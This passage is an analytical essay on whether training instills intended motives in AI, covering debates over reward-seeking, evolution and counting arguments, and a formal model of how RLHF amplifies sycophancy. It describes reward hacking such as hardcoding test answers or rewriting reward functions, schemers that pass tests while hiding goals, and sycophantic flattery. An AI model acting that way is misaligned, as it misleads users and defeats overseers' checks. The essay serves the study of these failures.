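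Turner argued that even if training selects for high reward, whatever the details, it does not follow that the trained agent seeks reward. Turner's example is an agent that earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, which is also the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things, so a reward-seeker has no advantage over an agent that simply likes red. Turner also borrowed a premise from the evolution argument, that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it. If so, "we selected for X" cannot by itself imply "we got something that pursues X".

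Critics replied that a training algorithm that doesn't itself pursue reward can still produce a network that does. If a machine has two levers and only the left one pays, a simple network trained on it learns to pull left. If the payoffs then swap, it keeps pulling left until more training slowly changes its habit. But the same algorithm can also train a network that has a memory and can see its past payoffs, on levers that swap from time to time. After training, with its weights frozen, this network might pull the wrong lever five times, receive nothing and switch, because it has learned to follow the reward. The example defeats any argument that relies on the training algorithm alone. It doesn't meet Turner's standard, though, because collecting the payoff is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between the payoff and the task.

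Language models are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, as Turner acknowledged in 2025. Turner had earlier assumed that a system early in training would have no thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. Training on varied tasks may then favour such thoughts. Asking "what will score well here?" helps with both mazes and sonnets, so every task can strengthen the habit, whereas only mazes strengthen a trick for solving mazes. *Physics of RL* gives a formal model of this effect, which depends on whether learning in one environment transfers to others.

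When language models began to exploit flaws in their scoring, many people asked whether Turner had been wrong. Turner replied in a later essay that "reward hacking" covers two things. One is specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected answers to a program's tests directly into the code. The other is reward optimisation, in which a model pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function. Turner held that nearly all known cases were specification gaming, and cited an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner thought reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, partly because models are trained on text saying that clever AIs seek reward, and might come to act that way. But Turner still predicted that it would not arise spontaneously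 from ordinary training.

Turner's distinction is sound, and it shows that the thesis offers little reassurance about honesty. A model can flatter users because raters rewarded flattery, without having reward as its goal. Training could therefore still produce sycophancy even if the reward-seeking argument were entirely wrong.

### Pope on evolution

Pope answers the evolution argument by pointing out, as Barnett and colleagues also do, that natural selection can influence a brain only through the genome. Pope compares the genome to an AI's training code, and the connections a brain builds up over a lifetime to a network's weights.

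Learning within a lifetime is also much faster than selection. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts twenty years, which gives each brain about 1.2 billion updates for every generation of selection on the genome. Selection this coarse could hardly give anyone a particular goal. In *My Objections*, Pope compares instilling a goal this way to landing a plane at a chosen airport by altering only the shape of its fuselage at take-off. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness to which a desire could be attached, whereas an AI trained on human text will have a concept of human values.

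Pope also denies that ice cream is a case of training going wrong in a new environment. An ancient human and a modern one are separate learners, and the modern one eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and, unsurprisingly, learns to want more. A worrying precedent would be a single learner that acquired one set of habits in training and then behaved quite differently elsewhere without further learning. Pope concludes that developers shouldn't reward AIs for bad actions, but admits that this is hard when the reward function is itself a learned network and nobody knows exactly what it rewards.

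Pope goes too far in concluding that evolution has no bearing on AI at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that if we dismissed every case whose mechanism we understood and which didn't apply directly to AI, we would lose almost every historical comparison. Evolution can still illustrate how old motives produce new behaviour. People have always feared death and cared about their families, but for most of history they had no way to eradicate smallpox. Once they did, these motives led them to build laboratories and international health agencies, which no ancestral environment had selected for. Abstract motives don't specify how to act on them, so even a model whose motives had survived training intact could act in ways that nobody had tested.

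The contrast between genomes and weights defeats the argument that training will miss its target because evolution did, but it doesn't show that training will hit its target. Pope finds learning within a human lifetime a more informative comparison, yet it also raises a problem for the strongest claims about training. Brains reinforce behaviour for decades, with billions of fine adjustments, and most people come to value their friends and their work more than reward. Pope and Turner both take this as evidence against reward-seeking, but it is also evidence that precise and prolonged training can leave a learner with values that differ from what the training rewards.

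### The parody of the counting argument

Belrose and Pope answer the counting argument by using the same reasoning to reach a conclusion known to be false, that training should produce networks that memorise their training examples instead of generalising. There are far more ways to memorise than to generalise, because a network that memorises can give any answers to problems it hasn't seen, while one that generalises has to give the right ones.

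Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000, or about 1.1 × 10^430,100,828, ways to assign a sum to every pair. The researchers trained the network on 992 problems. About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 of these assignments fit the training data perfectly. The share of those that get even half of the remaining problems right is so small that standard high-precision software rounds it to zero. But trained networks do generalise to problems outside their training data.

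Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues as evidence that neural networks can represent the bad assignments. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks scored almost perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on new data. In the space of possible weights, they often lay close to the good networks that ordinary training finds. This suggests that gradient descent avoids many bad solutions that exist near the good ones.

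They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", for example, would give every event a probability of one half. Similarly, most conceivable genomes that would build a creature as clever as a mouse would presumably not give it legs, but we can't infer from this that clever animals rarely have legs, because natural selection does not draw genomes at random.

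Defenders of the counting argument agree that functions should not all count equally. They weight each possibility by how readily a network would learn it, which usually means giving simpler ones more weight. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so the weighted count predicts that networks will learn addition, but it doesn't necessarily predict that they will learn good goals. In a comment on the essay, Byrnes treats counting and simplicity as two descriptions of the same argument. A list of possible goals that starts with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness", and a specification that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that fills in "helpfulness". If the goal is left blank, whatever happens to be in the blank becomes the goal.

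Another commenter doubted that counting still matters once the weights are in place. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, one can be confident that its bias is near 0.6, even though nearly all the possible biases are wrong. The same commenter described an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent learned to play a video game where the coin it was meant to collect always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin rather than follow any of the countless strange rules that would also have fitted those few episodes.

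Byrnes's main objection is that anyone who asks what a very powerful AI would want has already assumed that training produced an able planner. Deception takes planning, so a randomly chosen network is unlikely to be capable of it, and GPT-2 was not. But an able planner could get perfect training scores whatever its goal, because giving the right answers now is the best way to pursue any goal later. Byrnes accepts that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if scheming by models that understand their situation is ruled out for other reasons.

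This limits the parody, because researchers can catch a network that has memorised its sums by giving it new ones, but a schemer would pass that test. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues showing that performance in training predicts performance on quite different-looking tests. That supports generalisation beyond near-copies of the training data, but the systems studied had no reason to behave differently when tested. The parody refutes the bare inference from "most" to "probably" and puts the burden on pessimists to say which goals networks learn easily, but it does not show that those goals are good.

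Carlsmith also replied that some arguments for scheming don't count final networks. For example, a model might pick up a goal early in training, before it understands its situation, and start scheming to protect that goal once it does. This kind of argument depends on the order in which a model acquires its goals and abilities, which the addition example doesn't address.

### What the charge of inconsistency amounts to

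Optimists argue that training need not instill what it scores when they answer the reward-seeking argument, but that it largely does when they answer the evolution and counting arguments and make their own positive case. These claims are compatible because "what it scores" can mean either the score itself or the conduct that earns it. A model may learn to answer honestly because honest answers scored well, without ever wanting the score. Predicting that honesty is consistent with denying that the model will desire reward, so Pope's two statements do not contradict each other.

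A more serious charge is that the reasons optimists give for rejecting pessimistic arguments also count against their own case. Turner doubted that training favours reward-seekers, on the grounds that it equally favours anything else that goes along with reward. Honest answers went along with reward in training, but so did answers that merely sounded honest to the rater and, where raters liked agreement, answers that agreed with them. If scoring cannot distinguish a robot that wants reward from one that wants to tidy when both tidy equally well, it also cannot distinguish a model that cares about honesty from one that cares about seeming honest when both give the same answers.

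An optimist who uses Turner's reason therefore needs another reason to expect honesty. Better ratings could provide one if they included cases where honesty and the appearance of honesty earn different scores, just as moving the coin separated it from the right-hand wall. Without such ratings, the optimist must assume that the network itself is biased towards honesty. Belrose and Pope claim something like this when they write that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise as people want. But the scoring did not create that bias, so an optimist who relies on it is no longer explaining the model's honesty by the fact that raters rewarded it.

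### Three possible defences

The simplest defence is that training does no more than reinforce behaviour in the situations where it occurs. Pope states that training a model to do something in one circumstance makes it more likely to do similar things in similar circumstances. All three rebuttals fit this principle. The robot rewarded for tidying keeps tidying, people who have enjoyed ice cream eat it again, and a network trained on some sums can do other sums.

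This defence gives up most of carry-over, because its predictions depend on which circumstances count as similar. A network that has learned 992 sums evidently treats millions of others as similar. We can't infer from the principle whether a chatbot will treat the fifth hour of a conversation with a deluded user as similar to the short exchanges that raters judged. Pope grants that second-order effects, such as those of training new models on the output of old ones, may be less predictable. The principle also applies to bad habits. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes "kludges", collections of motives fitted to whatever succeeded in training, and gives saying sycophantic things to the user as an example. An optimist who adopts this defence can expect models to do what raters rewarded in situations like those the raters saw, but whether that amounts to honesty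 depends on the raters.

A more philosophical defence is that selection determines a model's behaviour, and there is no further fact about its goals to determine. Belrose and Pope hold that talk of a model's goals is only a way of classifying its behaviour. If they are right, there is no hidden desire for reward to worry about, and the goals counted in the counting argument do not exist. They illustrate this with a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate many possible plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. The system contains an explicit objective, but it will not start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits. They expect that if it searched through enough plans, it would find ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate.

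That is reassuring about blackmail, but not about the patients. A system that picks the answer a reward model rates highest could fail in the same way, with empty flattery in place of endless cleaning. Under this defence, the optimist also can't say that a model is honest in any sense beyond how it behaves. The pessimist can still worry that a model will behave well under observation and badly elsewhere. Without appealing to goals, the optimist has to argue directly that behaviour in untested situations will resemble behaviour in tested ones, which is again a claim about carry-over. The claim that gradient descent dismantles secret plots also becomes harder to state, since a plot that has no effect on behaviour in training is the sort of inner fact we have to ignore under this defence.

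Optimists can also credit pretraining. Pope writes that current models get their values and goal-directed behaviour much more from their training data than from their architecture or other technical settings. Evolution had no library of human writing to train on, so its failure is no precedent. If a model already has decent values, raters can reinforce those instead of a desire for reward, and the model's goals are not drawn at random from every possible goal. A critic can accept the factual premise about training data. Byrnes suggests in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that most of a language model's inclinations come from pretraining, with RLHF as a fine-tuning step.

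This removes the inconsistency, but again gives up most of the adaptationist explanation. It also weakens the rebuttal of the reward-seeking argument, because the text that taught the model about decency also taught it what reward is and how fictional AIs pursue it. Turner now takes reward optimisation more seriously for this reason. The defence will also become weaker if pretraining shapes less of the final model. *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* observes that AI companies have increasingly used training that does not imitate people, because imitation alone did not make models as capable as they wanted. Values learned from text then have to persist through longer training on other things.

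### The same charge against pessimists

Pessimists face a similar difficulty, because some have used two arguments with conflicting assumptions. The reward-seeking argument assumes that training makes a system pursue the training target, while the evolution argument assumes that it does not. According to Turner, Yudkowsky assumed in his widely read 2022 list of reasons for pessimism that reinforcement learning produces reward optimisers. In the same list, Yudkowsky argues that training hard on an exact objective does not make a system pursue that objective, and cites human evolution as the precedent. If pessimists count every possible result of training as a bad sign, their case also begins to look like a just-so story.

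The pessimists' best reply is that these predictions are alternatives, and only one needs to be true. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that predictions of reward-seeking, of Turner's context-dependent habits and of arbitrary long-term goals share the same justification, that a model with any of these motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides such motives into three families. Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence over how the model behaves after deployment. Schemers want that influence as a means to another goal. Kludges are mixtures of motives less directly tied to reward or influence that happen to add up to high-scoring behaviour. Since training leaves it uncertain which motive produces the behaviour, a pessimist can assign some probability to each family without contradiction.

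This reply is consistent, but it makes pessimism less certain. A mix of honesty, kindness and a liking for tidy prose would also be a kludge, and it is roughly what optimists hope for. Listing the possible motives does not show that the bad ones are likely, and the addition example is a problem for pessimists who try to show this by counting motives. Pessimists have a stronger argument when they predict which motives particular kinds of training favour. For example, researchers can test the prediction that more varied training favours reward-seeking by varying the training and checking the result. Optimists make the same kind of claim when they predict that moving the coin, or its equivalent in a set of ratings, will produce the intended goal.

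### A verdict on each kind of optimism

Turner's position is consistent because Turner explicitly claims only that existing arguments for danger fail, not that alignment is easy. Anyone worried only because of those arguments should worry less. Belrose and Pope go further and put the probability that future AI will spontaneously start to scheme at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming does not justify a number that low, and by their own reasoning they have no neutral starting probability to fall back on. The figure has to rest on their claims about what networks learn easily. They suggest, for example, that scheming needs long chains of reasoning, which shallow circuits handle badly, and sudden changes of behaviour in response to subtle cues, which networks tend not to learn. These are reasonable hypotheses about current networks, but they are far from enough to justify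 odds of a thousand to one against scheming in future ones.

The argument that gradient descent dismantles secret plots is the most vulnerable to the charge of inconsistency. It requires training to distinguish between motives, whereas the rebuttal of reward-seeking relies on training being unable to distinguish between motives that earn the same reward. Pope and Belrose can hold both views only if they limit the first to plots that lower the score.

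Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's claim that developers get what they train for is consistent if it is about behaviour. If they mean that developers also get the motives they train for, they need a reason to expect honesty rather than imitations of it, and their point about adjusting every parameter doesn't provide one.

Optimists who appeal to dog breeding have a more serious consistency problem if they also accept Pope's rebuttal of the evolution argument. Breeders act on genomes, just as natural selection does, and have no access to what a dog learns. If selection on genomes is too coarse to be evidence about AI, then the friendliness of dogs is no more informative than humans' use of contraception. These optimists could reply that the success of a coarse method is a reason to expect a more precise one to succeed. This is a fair argument, but it treats evolution as evidence about AI again,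 so the failures of selection on genomes count along with its successes.

People who think models learn good values from human text avoid the inconsistency. But their view now depends more on empirical facts, because it has to hold for models that spend much of their training on tasks with no human examples to imitate.

Optimists who rely on finding and fixing faults least need to rebut the pessimistic arguments. They can accept that raters sometimes reward the wrong thing, that evolution is a worrying precedent and that many goals fit the training data, as long as their tests reveal the resulting faults in time. A well-designed test can expose reward-seeking and sycophancy by making the honest answer the one that displeases the rater. But a competent schemer would try to pass that test too, so these optimists still need either an independent reason to think that scheming is rare or a way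 to detect it that doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour.

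## What theory says preference training selects

Several disputes between optimists and pessimists are ultimately about cases where two different motives earn the same score. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought such cases refuted the theory of natural selection. The replies to him affect what it can mean to say that training selected a model for being helpful.

### Flies and black dots

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* quotes a passage that uses Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where the frog lives, small black dots in the air are usually flies. A frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots snap at the same moments, catch the same food and leave equally many offspring, so natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Fodor asks which of the two targets frogs were selected to snap at. In *Why Pigs Don’t Have Wings*, he similarly asks whether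 polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. He knew of no version of adaptationism that could settle the question.

In preference training, helpfulness corresponds to the fly and the rater's approval to the black dot. As long as raters approve of exactly the helpful answers, a model that aims to help and a model that aims at approval write the same answers and get the same scores. The model's case is worse than the frog's in one respect, because a frog that eats only black pellets starves, whereas training makes a useless answer more probable if the rater marks it up. It also makes a helpful answer less probable if the rater marks it down. Sober's test, which changes one property while holding the other fixed, would therefore favour approval as the property selected for.

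Fodor allowed that when two traits always occur together, we can still say which was selected for if a mind did the selecting. Arches always come with spandrels, but we can say the builders wanted the arches because an architect had them in mind. We can also ask animal breeders which trait they are breeding for. Natural selection has no mind to consult, but developers can tell us what they want, and they say they want helpful models. An optimist might therefore think we know what preference training selects for.

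Developers' intentions reach the network only through the scores. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses a single quantity to describe the selection of AI agents, which is how often each action earns a reward in each situation. This quantity carries no information about who judges the agent or by what criteria. If one company wanted helpful models and another wanted popular ones, but both collected the same ratings and ran the same training, they would get the same model.

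### Goals as patterns of behaviour

Belrose and Pope think Fodor's puzzle rests on a mistake, a diagnosis they take from the philosopher Alex Rosenberg. Fodor assumed that a frog has an inner goal with a precise content, which selection then has to specify. Rosenberg replied that nothing in the physical world has contents that precise. We describe the frog as wanting flies because this sums up a regularity in its behaviour, and the summary is always a little imprecise. On this view, evolution and gradient descent have a much easier task than Fodor supposed, because they only have to produce systems that "behave the right way in all scenarios they are likely to encounter".

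Belrose and Pope add an engineering reason to doubt that networks have precise inner goals. A network that kept its goal separate from its general problem-solving ability would have to store information that is useless for its present goal, in case the goal changed. Training a whole network on a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts, so we shouldn't expect training to produce this separation.

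An optimist who accepts this answer can only use "genuinely helpful" to mean that the model behaves helpfully. Cases where helpfulness and approval coincide can't show whether training produced such a model, because a model that pursues approval would behave the same way in them. We could find out what a frog snaps at by flicking black pellets past it. We could similarly test a chatbot with a user who holds a false belief and would be pleased to have it confirmed. Correcting the user is helpful but may not win approval, so sycophancy is a decisive test of the adaptationist argument.

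The reassurance in Belrose and Pope's answer also depends heavily on the word "likely". In a footnote, they argue that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in some *possible* scenario. By that standard, two models that behave alike in every likely situation but differently in an unlikely one have different goals. Their view of goals gives no reason to disregard the unlikely situation, and situations that were rare in training may become common once millions of people use the model. They accept that it is an open question which of the patterns in the training data will have more influence in unfamiliar circumstances.

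We can also stop attributing precise goals to models and still hold that there are facts about what happens inside the network. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends describing models by their cognitive patterns, the computations that influence their actions, an idea it takes from the behavioral selection model. These patterns gain or lose influence through selection. One pattern might check a user's claim against facts the model has learned, and another might look for signs of what the user hopes to hear. Both would lead the model to agree with a well-informed user. There is a fact about which pattern is at work, even if there is none about what the model "really" wants, and knowing it would help predict what happens when the user is wrong.

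### Preference training as reweighting

If behaviour is what matters, a theory of preference training should predict how training changes it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive such a prediction from the objective that RLHF optimises. They write π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that a model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀ for the same probability before preference training. They call π₀ the base policy, although in practice it usually belongs to a model that has already been through SFT. For each prompt, RLHF tries to maximise

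E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E[*r*] is the average reward of the model's answers, and KL is a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. Raising β weakens the penalty for moving, so the model can move further from its starting point to increase its reward.

If training could adjust the probability of every answer to every prompt separately, the optimal policy would be

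π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*)

The new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by the weight exp(β*r*) and divided by *Z*, the average weight of the starting model's answers, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Belrose and Pope point out that this is equivalent to Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

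The effect on any particular behaviour follows in two steps. Let *g* be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, and let *w* stand for the weight exp(β*r*). After training, the average of *g* is E₀[*gw*] / E₀[*w*], where the subscript means that we average over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the old average, E₀[*g*], gives

change in *g* = Cov₀(*g*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*

The covariance is positive if answers that show the behaviour have larger weights, on average, than answers that don't. So when users state false beliefs, training makes a model more sycophantic if and only if answers that agree with them have larger weights, on average, than answers that correct them. The result holds for any behaviour we can identify in an answer, including behaviours that nobody meant to reward.

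### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists have used an equation of this form since 1970, when George Price published it to describe how selection changes the frequency of genes. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) writes it as

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E[*w* Δ*z*] / w̄

In biology, *z* is a trait such as body size, *w* is an organism's number of offspring, and a bar marks an average. The first term is selection, and the second is transmission, which covers any difference between offspring and their parents. If large animals have more young but the young tend to grow up smaller than their parents, transmission works against selection. *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025) notes that when the transmission term is much larger than the selection term, it overwhelms selection and the selected result is no longer stable.

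The result of Shapira and colleagues is the Price equation with the transmission term set to zero, with answers in place of organisms, exp(β*r*) in place of number of offspring, and agreement in place of body size. Setting the term to zero is justified for behaviour because an answer that endorses a user's mistake does so whichever version of the model wrote it, so that answer's trait cannot change between versions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the full equation for language models and makes this point about every trait measurable from the prompt and the answer alone.

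Traits inside the network are different because training could change them while leaving the model's answers the same. Suppose researchers measure how strongly a pattern of activity they associate with honesty appears while the model produces a certain answer. If training changes how strongly the pattern appears with that same answer, the change belongs in the transmission term. Setting the term to zero leaves out the possibility that a model gives the same honest answers as before but for a different reason.

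Soubki and colleagues could remove the transmission term for internal traits only by restricting the training. They trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic word problems, changing only the layers after layer 12, and measured 15 features of the activity at layer 12 during training. The selection term then predicted the step-by-step changes in these features with a correlation of 0.98. They acknowledge that freezing layers may be impractical in realistic training, so we can't learn from this experiment how large the transmission term usually is.

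The transmission term can also represent the side effects of training one network on many prompts. All the prompts share the same weights, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of other answers to other prompts. As a result, the trained model does not simply copy the answers that scored well, just as offspring are not copies of their parents. If an answer's "fitness" depends only on its own reward, as in the formula from Shapira and colleagues, these side effects have to go into the transmission term. Soubki and colleagues instead define fitness as the factor by which an answer's probability actually changed, so the covariance includes every side effect.

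Their version is always true, but it cannot predict anything, because applying it requires already knowing how the probabilities changed. Soubki and colleagues describe it as an accounting mechanism, and *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* makes the same point about the Price equation in general. The formula from Shapira and colleagues is more informative because it derives the weights from the rewards in advance, so experiments can prove it wrong.

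### A worked example

In one of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues used, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to every answer that agrees with this false belief and 0.5 to every answer that corrects it, and β = 2. Each answer that agrees then has a weight of exp(2), or about 7.39, and each answer that corrects the user has a weight of exp(1), or about 2.72.

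If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, the average weight is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72 = 4.12. Agreeing answers contribute 2.22 of this, so their new share is 2.22 / 4.12, or about 54%. Other starting points give quite different results.

| Agreement before training | Average weight | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.12 | 54% |
| 2% | 2.81 | 5% |
| 0% | 2.72 | 0% |

If an answer either shows a behaviour or doesn't, the change in the behaviour's rate equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the weights of the two kinds of answer, divided by the average weight, where *p* is the starting rate. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) measures variation, which is largest when the model shows the behaviour half the time and zero when it always or never does. If the model never agrees with the user's mistake, selection cannot make it start, however generously the raters would have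 rewarded agreement. This is the formal counterpart of Novick's point that selection cannot explain why a trait was among the variants.

Soubki and colleagues show the same thing in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They gave some answers a trait that, unlike quality, had no effect on reward. Training made the trait more common when it accompanied high quality and less common when it accompanied poor quality. When none of the answers had the trait, training did not introduce it.

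All three rows of the table assume the same ratings and the same optimisation pressure, so the differences between the finished models come entirely from their starting points. That counts against dominance. But dominance is a matter of degree, as we can see by rewriting the result in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't:

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + β × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting)

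The first term on the right comes from the starting model and the second from preference training. In the example, training adds 1. A model that starts at 2% has log-odds of about −3.9, so β would have to be nearly 8 for it to agree half the time. With enough pressure, training can overcome any starting probability except zero. But developers have good reason not to apply that much pressure, because the reward is only a proxy for what they want.

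A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, however small, but in practice training can reward an answer only if the model produces it. If the model writes eight answers to each question, as in Soubki and colleagues' work, a behaviour that occurs in 2% of answers will appear for about 15% of questions, and one that occurs in one in a million answers is effectively absent.

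Other toy models of reinforcement learning lead to similar conclusions. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how much a model's state at the start of heavy reinforcement learning matters, and describes the dynamics as "rich-get-richer". In the model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start, but the rarer it is then, the more varied the training has to be. An optimist who thinks honest answers come from pretraining therefore has to show that a given starting model produces them often enough for raters to reinforce.

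The formula also gives optimists some support. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user thinks, it nearly always corrects the user's mistake. Its responses then vary little, so even biased ratings do little harm.

### How rater bias enters the reward

Reweighting amplifies whatever the reward favours, but it doesn't explain why the reward would favour agreement. For that, Shapira and colleagues turn to the comparisons from which a reward model learns. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of raters preferring answer *y* to answer *y*′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

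P(*y* beats *y*′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))))

The reward difference is therefore the log-odds that raters will prefer the first answer. In the worked example, the gap of 0.5 means raters choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. With β = 2, that fairly mild preference raised agreement from 30% to 54%.

Raters' choices show whether they prefer agreement only when they compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. Only these mixed pairs can raise the scores of one kind of answer relative to the other. Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair statistic, *B*, as the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and there is unlimited data, *B* equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. When *B* is positive, weak optimisation makes the language model more sycophantic. This still holds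 if the choices fit Bradley–Terry only approximately, as long as *B* is large enough compared with the error.

The sign of *B* depends on how strongly each answer is preferred as well as how often the agreeing answer wins. Suppose that 95% of agreeing answers beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, and the other 5% are so bad that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 57% of mixed pairs, but *B* is about −0.08 because the strong preference against the few bad answers outweighs the weak preference for the rest.

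Very weak optimisation would make this model a little less sycophantic. But at β = 2, a model that started at 30% agreement would end up at about 48%, because the terrible answers have almost no weight and no longer offset the rest. Average scores are therefore a poor guide to the effects of strong optimisation, which depend much more on the highest-scoring answers. Strong optimisation can also reduce sycophancy if a few corrections earn exceptionally high scores.

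*B* measures a bias toward whatever the user believes, not toward one side of a debate. *B* can be positive both when one user claims a policy works and when another claims it fails, so developers won't remove the bias by including equal numbers of prompts from each side.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might have this bias. Raters may find agreement kinder or more supportive even when they don't share the user's belief, which studies of human ratings could test. Or they may share the mistaken belief and prefer the answer that matches it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Researchers could test this by having prompt writers and strangers rate the same pairs of answers.

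### A penalty on agreement

The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract an amount λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They choose λ to be just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement:

λ = (1/β) · ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

If this is negative, no penalty is needed. In the worked example, λ is ½ × ln(7.39 / 2.72), or 0.5, which exactly cancels agreement's advantage, so the model agrees 30% of the time after training, as it did before. Shapira and colleagues prove that the policy trained with this penalty is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model. In that sense, the penalty interferes as little as possible with whatever else the ratings teach. Since computing a separate λ for every prompt would take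 a lot of computing power and might not work on new prompts, they also derive a version with a single λ for all prompts.

The penalty only prevents sycophancy from growing, so the model in the example still endorses the mistake 30% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that three models had acquired most of their sycophancy by the end of SFT, and the penalty would help little with models like these.

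The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a model endorses a belief by choosing which facts to mention or by failing to object. Training against an imperfect detector encourages the model to agree in ways the detector misses. Someone also has to know which beliefs are false, because the penalty applies only to those. This is hardest when raters share the user's mistake, which is one of the situations that made the penalty necessary.

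Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who had reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward used to choose among several answers. Nobody has measured whether the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than cruder penalties.

### Tests with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using factual questions from an existing set of sycophancy tests. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was certain. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers from a model instructed to support the user's view and 64 from a model instructed to be accurate and correct any error. They scored all 128 with publicly available reward models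 trained on human comparisons.

Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The share was similar for three reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so a larger model did not solve the problem within that range.

So the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, which gives optimists some support. But they favoured the wrong answer on a third of them, which makes them far less accurate than the optimists' argument requires. The size of the problem is also uncertain, because some of the difference may come from a preference for warm or confident prose. The instruction to support the user probably made those answers more encouraging in tone as well as more agreeable in content, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. This is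 Fodor's problem again, since warmth and agreement went together in the answers that the reward models scored.

A further test examined whether these differences predict what happens under optimisation. The researchers used best-of-*N* selection, in which a model writes *N* answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. No training takes place, so the method can only choose among answers that the model already gives. If a model agreed 30% of the time and every agreeing answer outscored every correcting one, the best of four answers would agree 76% of the time. For best-of-*N*, Shapira and colleagues derive a covariance formula that needs no assumption about ideal training:

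change in *g* = *N* · Cov₀(*g*, *U*^(*N*−1))

*U* is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. As *N* grows, the formula gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers.

As predicted, sycophancy rose with *N* on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on prompts where correcting answers had scored higher. This is less surprising given that the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But the sorting relied on answers that different models were instructed to give, so the test shows that a gap measured on artificial answers carries over to answers that a model gives naturally.

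The researchers also compared an open Llama 3 model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, and found the second more sycophantic. That fits the theory, but they compared only one pair of models. The public reward models are much smaller than many that companies use, so the 30–40% figure may not apply to commercial systems.

### Where the idealisation fails

The formula assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and that training finds the exact optimum for each prompt separately. Neither assumption holds in real training, and an experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows that the difference can reverse the formula's prediction.

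They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint in the prompt such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. In different runs, the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control run had no hints. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints, changing the hint to see whether the answer changed with it.

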